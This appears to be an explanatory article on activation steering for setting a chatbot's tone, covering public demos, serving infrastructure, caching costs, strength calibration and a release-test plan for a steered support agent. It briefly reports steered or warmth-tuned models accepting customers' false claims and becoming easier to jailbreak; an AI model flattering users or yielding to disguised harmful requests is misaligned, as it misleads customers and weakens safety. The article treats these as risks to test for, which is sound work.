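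Users have already objected to a hidden change of this kind. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected, and this became part of the #keep4o dispute. In 46% of the posts in Wu's collection that contained a demand, campaigners wanted OpenAI to explain its changes, respond to users or take responsibility. In 42%, they wanted access to GPT-4o. Wu has not yet checked how reliably the software classified the demands, and the posts represent campaigners, not users in general.

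Companies have good reason to tell users how a chatbot's tone has been changed instead of which technique changed it, because training also shapes tone invisibly and no company could list every reward it used. A shop could write in its chatbot's settings, "This assistant is friendlier than the standard version. You can turn this down here." The same notice would suit a persona prompt, but it matters more with steering. Asking a steered chatbot to change its tone may do little, as Kirk and colleagues found at high steering strengths, so users need to know where the control is.

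The notice should also mention any side effects the operator has measured, such as a greater tendency to agree. It doesn't have to appear beside every reply. Some of Bo and colleagues' participants found a constant display of the strength distracting or judgmental, but they still wanted the option to look it up and change it.

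## Running steered models for the public

The best-known steered chatbot is a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic made it available to the public on claude.ai for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it would advise a user with $10 to spend to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it would write a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

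Anthropic found this direction through dictionary learning, which breaks activations down into recurring patterns called features, instead of computing it from a contrast set. Its researchers found millions of features in the model's middle layer (UCSF NeuroAI Lab, *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, 2024), and one of them responded to mentions and pictures of the bridge. A contrast set lets an operator choose a trait and then compute a vector for it, whereas an operator using dictionary learning has to search for a suitable feature and may not find one.

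Anthropic also clamped the feature, fixing it at a chosen value instead of adding the same amount each time. Parameterised steering works in much the same way. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a similar experiment, clamping made the model mention the Eiffel Tower more often without making the text less fluent, though earlier tests on Gemma models had found otherwise.

Golden Gate Claude showed that a large provider could run a steered model on its own website. But the steering changed what the chatbot tended to talk about rather than its tone, and Anthropic warned that the model might behave in jarring ways.

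### Ramp's Steer

Ramp, which sells expense-management software, built a public site called Steer, where users pick or enter a concept and talk to a model steered towards it. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes how the software computes a mean difference from about 70 pairs of sentences. One pair has a sentence about someone tracking receipts and expenses and another about someone tracking workouts and exercises. Most of the concepts are topics, but the ready-made ones include characters such as Rick Sanchez.

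Ramp Labs started with Qwen 2.5 7B. When they steered it strongly towards pizza, it switched to Chinese in the middle of a reply. It also became incoherent at moderate strengths, and a strength that worked for one concept could ruin replies about another.

They then moved to Gemma 3 27B, which stayed in English even when its text broke down. The old settings didn't carry over, so they tested eight sets of layers at five strengths each. They ran each of these 40 configurations on four concepts and eight prompts, and a judge model scored the 1,280 replies.

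| Layers steered in Gemma | Strength | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Five spread-out layers | 0.75 | 0% |
| 12 middle layers | 0.75 | 13% |
| 13 middle-to-late layers | 0.55 | 57% |
| 12 late layers | 0.55 | 83% |
| All 38 candidate layers | 0.35 | 73% |

Ramp Labs chose the five spread-out layers, where attention covers the whole conversation. In most of Gemma's layers, it covers only the last 1,024 tokens. The five layers may also have done well because they received less total steering. But 12 middle layers did far better than 12 late ones at a higher strength, so depth matters too. Each percentage comes from only about 32 replies.

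Users can choose a strength of 0.55, 0.75 or 1. The last is higher than any strength in the sweep. The fixed settings also only partly solve the calibration problem, because the vector for "marine biology" is longer than the one for "absurdism" and so needs a lower strength.

Ramp Labs call Steer an experimental project and couldn't justify paying for idle graphics processors (GPUs). But when Gemma had to load from scratch, the first word took 60 to 120 seconds to appear. They now save a snapshot of the GPU's memory with the model already loaded, which cuts the wait to 5 to 12 seconds.

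When users share one loaded copy of the model, only each user's vector has to be loaded separately. At two bytes per number, Gemma's 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, while five vectors of 5,376 numbers each take up 54 kilobytes, a million times less. A furniture shop could store a vector for every customer, but it would still have to pay for an idle GPU or make the first customer of the morning wait for the model to load.

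### Steering one request among many

A server processes tokens from many conversations in one pass to use a GPU efficiently. If two customers want different amounts of warmth from the chatbot, the software must change the activations for each conversation separately.

IBM's vLLM-Hook adds activation steering to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. In version 1, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a configuration file specifies the steering method, strength, layers and location of the vector. Any request can override these settings, so a shop could send the position of a customer's warmth slider along with each message.

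The post *vLLM-Lens* explains how a similar plug-in keeps requests apart. It looks up where each request's tokens begin and end in the shared batch, then steers only the tokens of requests that asked for it. A batch might look like this:

| Tokens in the batch | Request | Change at the steered layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | A complaint about a late sofa | Add 0.5v |
| 41 | A reply to a bereaved customer | Add 0.2v |
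| 42 | A reply with steering switched off | None |

How much steering slows the server depends on the software. Fast servers record the GPU's sequence of operations once and replay it for each token. Many research tools run their own code between layers, which prevents the replay. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the time between tokens. It rose by 154% with the research tool NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, but only 1.2% with their own system, which includes the steering in the recorded sequence.

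Other speed measurements vary in the same way. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports about 15 milliseconds per token with steering and 10 without. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports no measurable slowdown on Llama 3.3 70B. A company that tries steering in a research tool may therefore wrongly conclude that steering is too slow for customers.

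### The cost of a vector and a 500-token prompt

Adding a vector takes very little arithmetic. An activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so multiplying a vector by the strength and adding it at one layer takes 8,192 operations per token. If the server does the multiplication in advance, only the 4,096 additions remain for each token.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, give formulas for the cost of a prompt. For a model with L layers, H attention heads and activations of n numbers, a persona prompt of S tokens before a message of P tokens adds

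reading the prompt ≈ S × L × (24n² + 2n(2P + S))

each token of the reply = L × (4nS + 3HS)

The first formula gives the number of operations needed to process the persona prompt, and the second gives the number needed for each new token to attend to it. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and 32 heads, so a 500-token prompt before a 20-token message takes about 6.5 trillion operations to process and another 264 million for each token of the reply. The table gives the totals for a 150-token reply.

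| Work | Billions of operations |
|---|---|
| Writing the reply with no persona | 1,900 |
| Adding a 500-token persona prompt | 6,550 |
| Adding the same prompt, already cached | 40 |
| Adding a vector at one layer | 0.0012 |

The third row is the usual case for a shop, because its persona prompt is the same for every customer. For each token, the attention mechanism in every layer computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model uses when it processes later tokens. Prompt caching stores these lists and reuses them when a new request starts with the same text. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* says this has almost no downside and lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that use it.

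A cached prompt adds about 2% to the computation needed to generate a reply, while the vector adds less than 0.0001%. The number of operations is a poor guide to time, though, as the 1.2% slowdown in the OrigaMI test shows. A shop that uses a cached prompt would save little by switching to a vector.

### When the strength changes

Steering complicates caching. If the server adds a vector at layer 13, the keys and values from layer 14 onwards depend on the vector's strength, so those cached at a strength of 0.5 are wrong for a customer whose slider is at 0.2.

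A server may reuse saved states that were computed at a different steering strength. According to vLLM's *Prefix Caching*, vLLM chooses which states to reuse by comparing the tokens and a few other details, such as image identifiers. Steering strength is not among the details listed there. Unless the steering plug-in accounts for strength separately, a customer could get a reply that combines two strengths.

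An operator could process the prompt again after every change, which takes the full 6.5 trillion operations each time. It could instead give each strength its own cache by using the "cache salt", vLLM's label for keeping different users' caches apart. A slider with ten positions would then need up to ten copies of the prompt's states.

Steering only the chatbot's replies takes less computation, because all customers can share one unsteered prompt. But each reply becomes part of the conversation, so if a customer lowers the slider after five replies, the wording and cached states of those replies still reflect the old setting. Two customers with the same current setting could then get different replies if one of them had changed it earlier.

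Blum and colleagues' system cannot yet apply different interventions to requests that share a cached beginning. Bao and colleagues steer only a few tokens of the prompt, partly because steering every token can reduce a model's abilities. The cache stores the changed keys and values, which influence the whole reply without extra computation for each new token. However, if a slider controls the strength, the server must process the steered tokens again whenever the setting changes.

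### Access to the model's weights

Customers of a closed model usually can't steer it. They send text to the provider's server and get text back, so they can't read the model's activations to compute a steering vector, or add a vector to them while the model writes. A vector from an open-weight model wouldn't help, because the two models' activations may have different lengths and represent traits along different directions.

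These customers can write a persona prompt, and some providers also let them fine-tune a model. vLLM-Hook works only with open-weight models, according to IBM Think's *A new way of debugging open-weight models*. A provider could offer steering strength as a setting in its own service, but it would have to test how customers' vectors affected the model's safety.

A shop that wants to steer a chatbot's tone needs an open-weight model and a server it controls. IBM Think cites a ranking in which 84 of the 150 highest-performing models were open-weight, although only one was in the top ten. The shop must therefore decide whether finer control of tone is worth giving up a closed model that may answer customers' questions better.

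### Why one strength fails on some messages

A steering strength that works for most customers' messages can be too weak or too strong for others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* using 1.4 million steered replies from three models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. A judge model labelled each reply as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the reply no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise.

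As the strength rose, the success rate first increased and then fell. The range that worked differed greatly between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts. An invented example shows why this matters to a shop with a single warmth vector:

| Customer's message | Strengths that work |
|---|---|
| Asks when a sofa will arrive | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Complains about a broken table | 0.6 to 1.0 |
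| Cancels an order after a death | 0.2 to 0.5 |

No single steering strength works for all three cases. At 0.4, the reply to the complaint is cold, and at 0.7, the reply to the bereaved customer is incoherent.

Between 11% and 23% of the steered replies succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of vector. These figures include replies steered at many strengths that were clearly too low or too high, so a carefully tuned vector would do better. Concepts such as speaking as a caring peer worked more often than formatting rules such as using emojis.

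Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the first few tokens. They ran the same tokens through the model with and without steering, compared the activations at several layers, and used a classifier to predict one of the three labels from the differences. For mean-difference vectors, the classifier's macro-F1 was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 gives all three labels equal weight, and a perfect score is 1. The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the information the classifier used.

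A search guided by the classifier's predictions found a working strength 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating only 11% as many tokens.

A shop could also use such a classifier during conversations, checking the first few tokens of a reply and restarting it if the steering strength seems wrong. This would be most useful for preventing incoherent replies, since the classifier caught 87% to 93% of over-steered ones. Raising the strength whenever it predicted under-steering would be riskier, because it mislabeled 20% to 37% of successful replies as under-steered, and the shop would then increase the steering on replies that were already warm enough. Larger models might behave differently.

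### A release test for a warm support agent

Suppose the furniture shop has built a warmth vector for an open-weight model and is deciding how strongly to apply it. It should set its limits before seeing any results, because otherwise it may accept more errors just because it likes the tone. The figures in this example are invented.

| Test | Limit | Unsteered | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
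| Warmth, rated by people from 0 to 100 | At least 5 points higher | 50 | 57 | 63 | 65 |
| Wrong answers | At most 2 points higher | 4% | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| False claims accepted | At most 2 points higher | 3% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Harmful requests answered | At most 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Long conversations that break down | At most 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 6% |

The shop would choose 0.25. A strength of 0.5 is warmer, but it makes the chatbot accept too many false claims.

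People who resemble the shop's customers rate how strongly replies to typical customer messages show the target trait, without knowing which version wrote them. They should rate helpfulness separately. The shop should run its best persona prompt through all the same tests, because if the prompt does as well, the shop has no need to steer. The tests should include steering with a random vector as a control.

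The accuracy test should cover stock, delivery and returns, and should include questions from upset customers, because models fine-tuned to be warm made more errors when users were sad. It also has to be large enough. With 500 questions per version, a rise in the error rate from 4% to 5% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the real change could be anywhere from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.6. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,300 questions per version. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the margin too.

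In the sycophancy test, customers state beliefs about the shop's policies, such as being able to return a lamp after six weeks. Half of the beliefs should be true, because otherwise a chatbot that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score. If the chatbot can approve refunds, the shop should also test its refund decisions.

**Refusals.** Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering consistently changed how often attempts to get around a model's safety training succeeded. The shop should therefore test the chatbot with both plain and disguised harmful requests. If the chatbot refuses all 300 requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1%.

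Each test conversation should run for at least 30 turns and include ordinary tasks, a complaint and a personal disclosure. Reviewers check whether the chatbot repeats itself, grows colder or encourages a distressed customer's false beliefs. Some simulated customers should ask for a more businesslike tone. If the shop also uses activation capping, it should test steering and capping together.

**Rollback.** The shop needs to be able to turn the vector off quickly if something goes wrong. Blum and colleagues could do this in microseconds without interrupting service. Restarting the server instead took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3 32B, and conversations in progress lost their cached states. Turning the vector off doesn't change replies the chatbot has already written, so the shop should try it halfway through some test conversations and check that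 the next replies are normal. If they are not, it should clear the cache before the chatbot replies again.

If customers can set the steering strength with a slider, the company must test the whole range, not just the ends. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. This shows that a higher strength does not always produce more of the same trait, although Hewitt designed the vector to behave this way, and an ordinary warmth vector may behave more simply.

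The shop should also record the model version, vector, layers and strength used for each reply. Without this information, it couldn't reproduce a reply that a customer complained about. If it switches to a new model, it should repeat all its tests.

### What companies have disclosed

As of early December 2026, no large provider is known to have said that it uses trait vectors to set the tone of its main product, though one could be doing so without disclosing it. Golden Gate Claude comes closest, but Anthropic presented it as a research demonstration. Steer is also a demonstration, as is Neuronpedia's *Steering*, a page where anyone can adjust a model's features with sliders.

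Companies that sell or promote steering tools have made broader claims. In November 2024, Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* proposed using features to give a customer service agent a brand voice, or to serve ten groups of customers without maintaining a separate prompt for each. The company mentioned working with customers but named none and gave no results from a deployed chatbot. By February 2026, it had deprecated its demo and the API that gave developers access to the features.

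IBM Think says that several businesses use vLLM-Hook, but it names only one, the start-up KRNEL, and doesn't say what any of them use it for. The plug-in can also detect attacks and rank documents, so a business may use it without steering a model.

There is better evidence that companies read a model's activations in their products than that they change those activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed probes, small classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of misuse. The probes flag requests for closer inspection and do not change the chatbot's tone.
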